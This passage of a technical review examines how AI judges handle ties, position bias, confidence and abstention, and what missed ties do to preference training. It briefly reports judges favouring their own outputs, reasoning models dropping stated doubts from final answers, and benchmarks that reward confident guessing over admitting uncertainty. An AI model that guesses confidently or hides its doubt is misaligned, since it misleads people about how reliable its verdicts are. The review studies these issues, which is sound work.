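Xu and colleagues also counted the instructions that produced non-transitive results, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The count rose from 47 to 92 when any departure from a 50% preference was treated as a win, but fell from 153 to 144 when preferences between 47.5% and 52.5% were treated as ties. They conclude that a tie option strengthens position bias and makes non-transitive results more likely.

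The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The consistency test requires the judge's preference to fall on the same side of 50% in both orders of the answers. A judge that declares a tie both times has not changed its verdict, but it may still fail the test, depending on how the calculation converts a tie into a preference.

Their definition of non-transitivity also counts some reasonable ties as violations, because it includes cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Suppose a judge ignores differences smaller than 0.41, the threshold used earlier for Rao and Kupper's model. If A is 0.3 better than B and B is 0.3 better than C, both pairs tie. But A is 0.6 better than C, so A should win. A judge that correctly declares ties on close pairs will therefore produce more of these supposed violations than one that names a winner every time.

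The tie option may still have made some verdicts less stable. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may choose a tie instead of looking for subtle differences, and Zhao and colleagues found judges that declared a tie with the answers in one order but picked the better answer in the other. Publishing the number of declared ties in each order would show how much of the drop in consistency came from real changes of verdict.

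### "No preference" on one criterion

A tie option can also apply to each criterion separately. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a knockout tournament to choose among several solutions to a problem. In each match, five AI judges compare two solutions, and each judge considers one aspect, such as logical soundness or knowledge of the subject. A judge can answer "no preference", because both solutions may be equally right or wrong on that aspect and a forced choice would add noise.

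These abstentions count for neither side. The solution with more of the remaining votes wins, and an even split leads to a random choice. In one example, two solutions to a counting problem differ in whether they count rotations separately. Four judges chose the correct solution, while the judge that checked units had no preference. If forced to choose, that judge would have had to vote on a difference unrelated to units.

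When GPT-5.2 wrote eight solutions per problem, the method chose a correct one on 82.7% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A tournament that asked five times which solution was better overall did so on 69.3%. This comparison shows the benefit of separate criteria but not of the "no preference" option. Measuring that option's benefit would require running the same tournament with forced votes.

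## Ties created by swapping the order or repeating the question

Many recorded ties are imputed. Under the usual protocol, which Zheng and colleagues used in 2023 and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommends, the judge compares the answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Here is an invented judge that never says "tie", after 100 pairs of answers, X and Y:

| Choice when X comes first | Choice when Y comes first | Pairs | Recorded result |
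|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 34 | X wins |
| Y | Y | 31 | Y wins |
| X | Y | 30 | Tie |
| Y | X | 5 | Tie |

The judge named a winner in all 200 calls, yet its recorded tie rate is 35%. In 30 of the 35 ties, it chose whichever answer came first.

Zheng and colleagues also mention asking the judge only once, with the answers in random order. Over many comparisons, position bias then helps both systems about equally. This method creates no ties, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

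In their early tests on pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 gave consistent verdicts in only 23.8% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75%. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt raised consistency to 56.2% and removed the lean towards the first answer. Much of the apparent position bias was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A".

The direction of the bias varies too. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the order of pairs of news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 conflicts and also leaned heavily towards the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142, with a much weaker lean.

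### Five judges on 4,000 battles

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, report enough detail to separate declared ties from order conflicts. They preregistered the prompt, the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the main results. Five judges compared the answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles, each in both orders, and could reply A, B or tie. A battle counted as a tie if the two verdicts chose different systems or either was a tie.

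Han and Kim call a battle order-consistent if both verdicts chose the same system or both were ties. Subtracting the inconsistent battles from the recorded ties therefore leaves the battles in which the judge declared a tie both times. All figures are percentages of battles.

| Judge | Recorded ties | Order-inconsistent | Tie declared in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
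| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22.1 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.9 | 14.2 | 0.7 |

The judges declared a tie both times in fewer than one in ten of the recorded ties. They may have declared somewhat more ties than the last column suggests, because a battle with a tie in one order and a winner in the other counts as inconsistent. If every inconsistent battle were like this, 6.3% of Opus's single calls and 11.4% of Luna's would have ended in a tie. The published figures do not show how many were like this.

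Low numbers of ties are partly to be expected on this sample, because Han and Kim kept only battles in which the visitor had chosen a winner. This step removed 27% of the votes that remained at that stage, and those were the battles in which a tie was most likely to be right. Some of the remaining battles were surely close, since one visitor's choice is weak evidence of a clear difference, but the study cannot show that the judges declared too few ties.

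Repeated runs offer a hint about where the conflicts come from. Han and Kim had each judge assess 500 of the battles three times in both orders, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same recorded result every time, so a fresh run would not have turned its ties into wins. However, they ran this judge at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely output, so even a very slight preference would have looked stable.

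Han and Kim counted each recorded tie as half a win for each side when they ranked the nine systems. They compared each judge's ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Luna, with the most ties, had by far the lowest value, at 0.17. Among the other judges, more ties did not mean a worse ranking. Haiku reached 0.89 with 17.5% ties, while Opus reached 0.67 with 11.6%. Luna also ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its low value better than the ties do.

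### Order conflicts in relevance judging

The ties in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the study of search results, are all order conflicts, and they make up 24–45% of pairs, depending on the model. The four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, had to choose the more relevant of two passages and had no tie option. The lowest rate, 23.8%, is doubtful because that model's shares of right, wrong and tied pairs add up to only 94%. A tie rate of about 30% would fit its other figures.

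The paper concludes that the models do not detect the difference in quality between the passages and default to a tie. But a model that must name a winner cannot default to a tie, and the models' probabilities do not suggest indecision. On about three-quarters of the tied pairs, the model chose a different passage in each order and gave both choices a probability above 95%.

The error counts also suggest that position affected the choices. On the 2019 queries, Qwen-3-8B chose the worse passage in both orders for 4.0% of pairs and chose different passages in the two orders for 45.4%. One of the two choices in each contradictory pair was wrong, so the model was wrong in 26.7% of its calls (4.0 + 45.4/2). If position had no effect and the two calls erred independently, it would have been wrong twice on at least 7.1% of pairs (0.267²), and on more if some pairs were harder than others. The actual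 figure, 4.0%, is lower, so errors in one order tended to go with correct choices in the other, as would happen if the model favored one position. Gemma-3-4B's figures show the same pattern. Those for Llama and Mistral are consistent with ordinary randomness.

The conflicts were still informative, since they were more common when both passages were relevant and one was only somewhat better. When Qwen-3-8B chose the same passage twice, it was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for its single calls. Discarding contradictory verdicts was therefore a useful filter, but it is odd to treat them as judgments that the passages were equal, because the models' verdicts also conflicted in nearly a third of the pairs that set a best passage against an irrelevant one.

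### A preference weaker than the pull of position

A simple calculation explains how order conflicts can track closeness and position bias at once. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) asks for verdicts on a five-step scale, from +2 ("A much better") through 0 (a tie) to −2 ("B much better"). The preference for a candidate answer, q, changes sign when the candidate moves from place A to place B, while the pull of position, b, stays the same:

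verdict with the candidate in place A = q + b

verdict with the candidate in place B = −q + b

Here, q is half the difference between the two verdicts, and b is half their sum. Suppose the judge answers "A much better" (+2) when the candidate comes first and "A slightly better" (+1) when it comes second. Then q = 0.5 and b = 1.5. The usual protocol records a tie because the judge chose the first answer both times, but the judge favored that answer more strongly when the candidate came first, which suggests a mild preference for the candidate.

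In this model, the two verdicts point to different answers whenever b is larger than q in absolute value. An imputed tie then means that the judge's preference was weaker than its position bias. This is a kind of closeness, much like falling within the threshold h in Rao and Kupper's model, except that nobody chose the threshold. A heavily biased judge would produce imputed ties even on answers that are easy to tell apart. A judge with no position bias and no randomness would never produce one by contradicting itself, however similar the answers were.

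Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found both parts of this pattern. They had six judges compare texts that people had already rated: 200 school reading passages, judged by how easy they are to understand, and 200 student essays. The table shows results for three of the judges. "Close" pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in human ratings, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

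| Judge and texts | Conflicts, close pairs | Conflicts, far pairs | Conflicts that favour the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, passages | 34% | 4% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B, passages | 27% | 3% | 89% |
| Ministral-3-14B, essays | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, passages | 91% | 54% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B, essays | 81% | 47% | 100% |

Every judge gave conflicting verdicts more often on close pairs, which is evidence that the conflicts reflect indecision. But indecision alone would produce conflicts that favour each position about equally. In ten of the twelve combinations of judge and kind of text, at least 86% of the conflicts favoured one position, and the position GPT-5.4-mini favoured changed with the kind of text.

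Brocai and Becker argue that conflicting verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, because swapping the ranks of two nearly equal texts barely changes it. Gemma-3-4B contradicted itself on 78% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on only 22%, yet their rankings of the passages correlated almost equally with the human one (0.68 and 0.69). Across the twelve combinations, the quality of the ranking correlated strongly with consistency on far pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on close pairs (0.25). This is a reasonable defence of using such judges for ranking, but a weaker one of using them to decide whether two particular answers are equal.

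The share of ties also depends on the prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, under the same swap rule, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 32.8% of comparisons with a plain prompt and 12.5% with one that also required a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with human labels rose from 58.8% with the plain prompt to 69.5% with the longer one, so people probably preferred one answer in many of the extra pairs that the plain prompt left tied.

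A control with identical answers will not reveal order bias. The judges of Zheng and colleagues always declared a tie on identical answers but were strongly biased on similar ones, and Zhao and colleagues saw order effects only after adding citations to one answer. In *The Format is the Filter*, DeepSeek declared a tie in 95.8% of comparisons between an answer and itself, but when the answers differed, its scores shifted towards the answer in second place by an average of 0.33 points.

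A useful baseline for AI judges would be how often people reverse their own verdicts when the order of the answers changes. Feng, Wang and colleagues come close to measuring this, but they gave the two orders to different annotators so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The inconsistency they found therefore includes disagreement between people, so it isn't directly comparable to how often an AI judge contradicts itself.

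### Asking the same question again

Verdicts can change even when the answers stay in the same order, because a language model normally picks its words at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often this happens. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The *flip rate* of a question is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one.

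The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Most questions got the same verdict nearly every time, though eight of the 29 had flip rates above 20% for each judge. The highest was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question. The most common verdict on that question appeared in 22 of 50 runs, so A, B and tie must each have appeared at least six times.

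A developer could record a tie whenever two such calls disagree. If a judge chooses X in 80% of calls whatever the order, this rule records a tie 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the judge clearly leans towards X. More calls remove most of these ties, since X wins a majority of 11 calls about 99% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, 11 calls were also enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-call verdict with 95% probability. On the 15 least stable questions, even 50 calls were not always enough.

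These flips are not purely random, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order between trials. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers run the model, but the shuffled order could also cause them.

The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions, but this is harder to use as a measure of position bias because that answer always came from GPT-4o-mini itself and the other from GPT-4o. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have been favouring its own writing. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that repeated verdicts changed most often on nearly tied pairs, but the judge always saw the reference answer first, and the researchers did not swap the order on those pairs.

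In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of wording, order and chance. Each vote in their experiments consisted of four calls, which used two differently worded prompts with the answers in both orders. An even split, with two calls for each answer, counted as no decision. The table shows what those splits consisted of, and each row covers 3,200 votes.

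| Judge and temperature | Even splits | All four calls chose the first answer | All four chose the second | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 1 | 601 | 357 | 29 | 215 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 0 | 929 | 905 | 4 | 20 |
| Gemma4-31B, 1 | 240 | 221 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemma4-31B, 0 | 250 | 233 | 12 | 5 |

Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to zero made its verdicts more repeatable but raised the share of split votes from 19% to 29%. At temperature zero, identical calls almost never disagreed, and 905 of the 929 even splits came from Qwen choosing whichever answer was shown first every time.

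Chance cannot account for this. At temperature zero, Qwen had 909 votes in which all four calls followed the same position, and 19 in which one prompt followed the first position and the other followed the second. If order had no effect, these two counts should be about equal.

The researchers also tried to influence the ties by telling Qwen, at temperature 1, that the better candidate in the collection was usually B, the label of the second answer. Splits in which Qwen always chose the first answer fell from 11.0% to 4.2% of votes, and those in which it always chose the second rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. The same kind of hint had no clear effect on Gemma's splits. Because the first answer was always labeled A, the experiments do not show whether Qwen followed the position or the letter, the distinction that mattered for Claude-v1.

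An even split can also hide a preference for the right answer. Feng, Meng and colleagues analyse a judge that always chooses the right answer when it comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second, so it is right in 60% of calls on average. In a vote of four calls, two in each order, the right answer wins both calls in which it comes first. The vote splits evenly if the right answer loses the other two, which happens 64% of the time (0.8²). A judge that is right 60% of the time in either order splits evenly in only 35% of votes. More calls would remove most of the biased judge's ties, because the right answer needs to win only one of the calls in which it comes second. With ten calls in each order, the biased judge would split evenly in about 11% of votes (0.8¹⁰), but a judge that always chose the first answer would still do so every time.

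Some of those ties prevent wrong decisions. With four calls, the biased judge decides correctly in 36% of votes and never wrongly, while the unbiased one is right in 48% and wrong in 18%. Which judge is better depends on how much worse a wrong decision is than no decision.

Repeating the question in one order cannot show whether a judge prefers an answer or the position it appears in. Suppose that both prompts choose X in 99% of calls when X comes first. If they choose X just as often when it comes second, a vote of four calls, two in each order, will tie 0.06% of the time. If they instead choose whichever answer comes first in 99% of calls, the vote will tie 96% of the time.

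### Preferences that survive a swap

Swapping the order of the answers catches a judge's preference only if it is for a position. If the judge favors an answer for some irrelevant feature, it picks that answer in both orders and the protocol records a win.

Formatting is a clear case. *Judging the Judges* includes pairs with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. The expected verdict is a tie. The paper subtracts the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for Markdown, averaged over both positions:

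| Judge | Markdown minus plain prose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Applying the swap rule changed these preferences by at most 0.06. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73–97% of cases. Readers may well find formatted text easier to use, but those judges preferred it much more strongly than these two people did.

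Swapping the order also left preferences for particular developers in place. In the Arena battles, Han and Kim found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems 0.10 higher than visitors did, on a scale where a win is 1 and a tie 0.5. GPT-6 Luna scored them 0.25 higher, so a judge can favour a developer other than its own. These gaps could reflect better judgment than the visitors', but swapping the order cannot show whether they do, either.

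The swap rule can therefore add ties where one answer is better and miss them where the answers are equal. Whether it improves the results depends on how many pairs have equal answers. In *Judging the Judges*, the rule was tested with five judges. On MT-Bench, where people often declare ties, it raised every judge's agreement with the human labels, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other looks appealing, it lowered every judge's accuracy, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Part of that loss arises because a tie earns no credit, while a single call on a pair with conflicting verdicts would be right in one of the two orders.

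## Whether judges know when they cannot tell

When an AI judge names a winner between two close answers, it may be unable to detect that they are close. It may also detect this but name a winner anyway, because its instructions or training favour a definite answer. If it can detect closeness, a different prompt or a threshold could produce the missing ties. If it can't, the judge itself would have to be improved.

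The obvious sign to look for is the judge's confidence, which researchers measure either by reading the probability that the model assigns to its verdict or by asking the judge to state how sure it is. A judge is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 verdicts given at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. If only 65 are right, the judge is overconfident by 15 points. The *calibration error* is the average size of such gaps across all levels of confidence.

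A judge's confidence can have a low calibration error and still not help anyone decide which verdicts to doubt. For example, a judge that is right on 75% of pairs and always reports 75% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about whether a verdict is right, and 1 if every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

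### Confidence in right and wrong verdicts

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the study of search results, found that the judges' confidence hardly differed between right and wrong pairwise verdicts. On the 2019 queries, Gemma-3-4B's confidence averaged 97.9% when it was right and 96.3% when it was wrong. For Qwen-3-8B, the figures were 97.4% and 94.6%. The paper concludes that confidence is not a useful sign of reliability.

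These averages are not conclusive, because a small difference in confidence near 100% can still help to rank verdicts. Qwen's average doubt was 2.6% when it was right and roughly double that, 5.4%, when it was wrong. The averages also exclude every pair on which the model reversed its verdict when the order of the answers changed.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) directly measured how well judges' confidence separates their correct verdicts from their wrong ones. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. The models' stated confidence was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.45–0.50. The probabilities they assigned to their verdicts did better, at 0.66–0.80. These probabilities therefore contained some information about the models' errors that was missing from their stated confidence.

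For Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, written confidence had a lower calibration error than the probabilities (9.6 points versus 18.5) but also a lower AUROC (0.48 versus 0.74), so choosing between them by calibration error alone would have meant choosing the wrong signal.

Averaging the probabilities over both presentation orders raised the AUROC slightly further, to 0.69–0.82. Position bias also shows up as uncertainty in the average. If a judge gives 99% probability to whichever answer comes first, each answer averages 50%.

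The newest judges are much better at stating their confidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 for a verdict and a probability. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively right answers. The older open models performed at chance on RewardBench, among other benchmarks. The two studies used different prompts and samples, but these are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

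Still, GPT-6 was at least 90% confident in 41% of its errors on RewardBench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 53%.

Li and colleagues mainly studied Jev, a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight decision models with seven language models as judges. It measured calibration only for the decision models, whose calibration errors ranged from 7 to 25 points on general requests. The worst, Solar Decide, gave its verdicts an average probability of 90% but was right in 67% of cases. Some of the rejected answers in that dataset may be as good as the preferred ones, so part of the gap could come from confident verdicts on pairs of equally good answers.

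Verdicts given with low confidence were easier to overturn. When the researchers added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer, the decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. However, an emotional tone or an invented citation in the better answer reversed even confident verdicts.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, measured calibration error for both kinds of judge. The four best-calibrated decision models had errors of 1.9–3.1 points, and the four language models had errors of 3.8–8.7 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest error of the language models, though it was also the most accurate of them. It was wrong on only about 7% of pairs in the two pairwise benchmarks reported for it. If the calibration figure covers the same pairs, overconfidence can account for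 at most about 7 of the 8.7 points, so Opus must sometimes have been less confident than its accuracy justified.

### Letting a judge abstain or pass the case on

If a judge's confidence is informative, the judge can withhold its verdict when its confidence falls below a threshold. The share of pairs it still judges is its *coverage*. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the threshold so that the remaining verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. They tested thresholds on a few hundred pairs with human labels, starting with the strictest, and stopped before the upper estimate of the disagreement rate exceeded the target. The method guarantees the chosen rate only if later pairs resemble the labelled ones.

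They also replaced the judge's own confidence estimate, because it was too high. GPT-4-turbo was right on 72.4% of the AlpacaEval pairs, and its confidence had a calibration error of 21.7 points. In the replacement method, the model judges each pair up to five times, reading examples of a different annotator's preferences before each judgment. Confidence falls if these simulated annotators disagree. This cut the calibration error to 9.5 points and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

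The full system tried Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, moving on whenever a judge was too unsure. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, it gave verdicts on 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% covered 95.2% of pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of splits. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that this simpler method met an 85% target in none of the runs on two other datasets. The paper trains a separate estimator of confidence and reports higher success rates.

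Badshah and colleagues set the threshold by scoring the verdicts above it on labelled pairs. With a 10% error limit, each right verdict subtracts 0.1 and each wrong one adds 0.9, and the total must be −1 or lower. A hundred accepted verdicts with nine errors pass (−9.1 + 8.1 = −1), while a hundred with ten errors fail (−9 + 9 = 0). The next table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge could give a verdict at its threshold. Actual error rates were 9.7–9.9%.

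| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4 | 89.2 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2 | 98.3 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3 | 93.5 | 58.3 |

On the two sets of human votes, even the largest of these models had to withhold more than 40% of its verdicts to be right nine times in ten on the others. The withheld verdicts were still better than chance. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 76.7% of all MT-Bench pairs and on 90.2% of those it accepted, so it was right on about 61% of the rest. Recording the rest as ties would discard a weak but real preference.

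Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge avoids that loss. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the others to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, this system escalated 31% of cases, cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate. The saving depends on how hard the pairs are, since the system escalated 25% of them on RewardBench and 65% on JudgeBench. Subramanian matched Opus's 91.7% accuracy on LLMBar by escalating 17% of cases.

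Other work extends abstention beyond a single comparison. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure about a factual answer looks up evidence, and abstains only if it is still unsure. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among several answers, where higher confidence no longer reliably means closer agreement with people. Its method makes a shortlist that probably contains the answer people like best, then chooses from it or abstains.

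Judges can also be highly confident when their verdicts are little better than guesses. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether general answers contained made-up claims, without a reference to check against. The judges were right 53.5–56.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but their average confidence was 91–96%. Discarding verdicts below a confidence threshold would still have kept most of them. Wrong human labels may partly explain the low accuracy, since the researchers found many elsewhere in the same dataset.

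### Predicting when people will disagree

When the choice between two answers depends on taste, people can disagree with a reasonable verdict. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore treats confidence as an estimate of the share of people who prefer the first answer. If people are evenly split, the right confidence is 50%, and a judge that reports 95% is biased even if it can give good reasons for its choice.

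Jung and colleagues tested whether their system abstained on the pairs that divide people. They collected three to five human verdicts per pair on Chatbot Arena. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the system judged, compared with 81.5% on those where it abstained. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much wording the answers shared or in their relative length, so the system was not just abstaining on answers that looked alike.

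The difference is real but small. With so few annotators, even random votes would produce an average majority of about 69–75%. People therefore shared a preference on many of the pairs the system left out.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed only 56% of the time on which argument was more persuasive. The judge's choices correlated with the share of people who preferred each argument (0.49), and it matched the majority more often where people agreed more. These results show that the judge was somewhat sensitive to human opinion, but the study did not measure how unsure it was.

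Agreement among several AI judges is a poor guide to how confident to be in their verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, using 1,000 items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 items and matched the human majority on 90.9% of those. If the models had erred independently, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong, but they tended to make the same mistakes. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Kohli also cites Jiang and colleagues' finding that AI judges are poorly calibrated on items that divide people.

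Models can also hesitate more than people do. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and three annotators could choose either of two sides or "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common disagreement was that the model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" and the annotator picked a side. The models also hesitated on the same dimensions as people. The disagreement result does not give an overall rate of hesitation, because it leaves out cases where model and annotator agreed, but it is evidence against a general inability to withhold a verdict.

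### Questions that have no answer

Outside judging, language models often answer questions they should not. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some depend on personal opinion, and others lack a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. A model passes if it says it does not know, points out the problem or asks for clarification.

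Models abstained on almost all of the unanswerable questions in some datasets and almost none in others. Model size made little difference, since Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as the version with 8 billion.

Two models trained to reason, one based on Llama 3.3 and one on Qwen 2.5, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting them reason for longer generally improved their accuracy on answerable questions but further reduced abstention. Their final answers sometimes left out doubts they had expressed in their reasoning.

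That last result suggests that the problem is a habit of answering more than a lack of self-knowledge. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. A carefully written system prompt also made models abstain more often in AbstentionBench, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes how the models reason about uncertainty.

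All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the evidence from 2026 is thin. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks, annotators labelled 200 responses. In half of these cases, the model should not have acted. The models abstained in about 32% of the 200 cases, or 64. Even if all 64 abstentions were correct, the models acted in at least 36 of the 100 cases where they should have abstained. Abstention was therefore still unreliable, but AgentAbstain and AbstentionBench use different tasks, so we cannot tell from this result whether abstention had improved.

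### How scoring rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces models' habit of guessing when unsure to the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at someone's birthday would be right about once in 365 tries. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

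A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, and developers who optimise for such benchmarks will favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, because a few extra tests of honesty would not outweigh those benchmarks. Consistent with this argument, AbstentionBench found that the Tülu 3 models abstained less after the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

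Scoring a judge on accuracy creates a similar incentive, because the judge can do best by never declaring a tie, as the earlier example with single votes showed. Its lack of ties then doesn't show whether it can detect how close the answers in each pair are.

Unlike "I don't know", however, a tie can earn credit, so the outcome depends on the scoring rule. The table compares three rules for pairs on which 40% of human labels are A, 25% are B and 35% are ties:

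| Scoring rule | Expected score for "A" | Expected score for "tie" |
|---|---|---|
| One point for matching the human label | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| The same, after dropping pairs that people called ties | 0.62 | 0 |
| Minus one for confusing a tie with a win, minus two for naming the opposite winner | −0.85 | −0.65 |

Dropping human ties recreates the situation that Kalai and colleagues describe, because a judge can then never score points by declaring a tie. Under the third rule, a tie becomes the best answer to the same pairs, since it avoids the 25% risk of the most heavily penalized mistake.

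Developers can also score the judge's probabilities instead of a single verdict. One standard rule adds up the squared differences between the judge's three probabilities and the actual outcome, counting the label given as 1 and the others as 0. If the true probabilities are 40%, 25% and 35%, a judge that reports them has an expected penalty of 0.655, compared with 1.2 for one that reports A with certainty. The expected penalty is lowest when the judge reports the true probabilities.

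### Not knowing the winner and knowing there is none

Abstaining and declaring a tie are different tasks, so poor abstention does not prove that judges avoid ties. A judge should abstain when it lacks the information to decide, and declare a tie when it finds the answers equally good. If two answers name "red" and "green" as colours of the rainbow, a judge can be certain that both are correct and should declare a tie. A judge comparing two long proofs that it cannot follow should abstain, since one of them may be wrong.

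A judge that can only choose A or B cannot express this distinction. It might give each answer 50% in both cases. With a tie option, its probabilities could differ sharply:

| Situation | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is sure that the answers are equal | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| The judge is sure that one is better but not which | 48% | 48% | 4% |

Most of the evidence on judge confidence comes from forced choices. Jung and colleagues measured calibration on pairs without ties, Badshah and colleagues removed ties from their data, and Subramanian used only the MT-Bench pairs for which people had chosen a winner. Their results show that confidence can identify likely errors, but not whether it drops when two answers are equally good.

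Low confidence often reflects the judge's limits rather than the closeness of the answers. In Li and colleagues' study, Jev's confidence was below 60% on 214 items. Jev was right on 55.1% of them and GPT-6 on 69.6%, so many had a correct verdict that a stronger judge could reach. Recording them all as ties would have hidden the differences between the answers.

Separating the two causes after the fact requires assumptions. The statistical model from Zhang and colleagues, used earlier for the news summaries, estimates how ambiguous each pair is and how often each rater, human or AI, confuses one verdict with another. It assumes that each rater's pattern of confusion is the same for all pairs of one kind. A judge that confuses verdicts mainly on difficult pairs would violate that assumption, and the model could then count the judge's failures as ambiguity in the pairs.

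## How false winners and missed ties act on preference training

Preference training usually starts from records of one chosen and one rejected answer, with no way to record a tie. In these records, a false winner looks the same as a justified one. The effect on training depends mainly on whether the false winners have something in common, such as visible citations.

### The loss for a single verdict

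The margin of a record is the reward model's score, r, for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one:

m = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

The Bradley–Terry model converts the margin into a predicted probability that the chosen answer wins, using the logistic function σ:

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The loss is −ln σ(m), and training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss. A margin of 0 means a predicted 50% chance of winning and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 means an 88% chance and a loss of 0.13, while a margin of −2 means a 12% chance and a loss of 2.13. The loss never reaches zero, so every record keeps pushing its margin up. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4.

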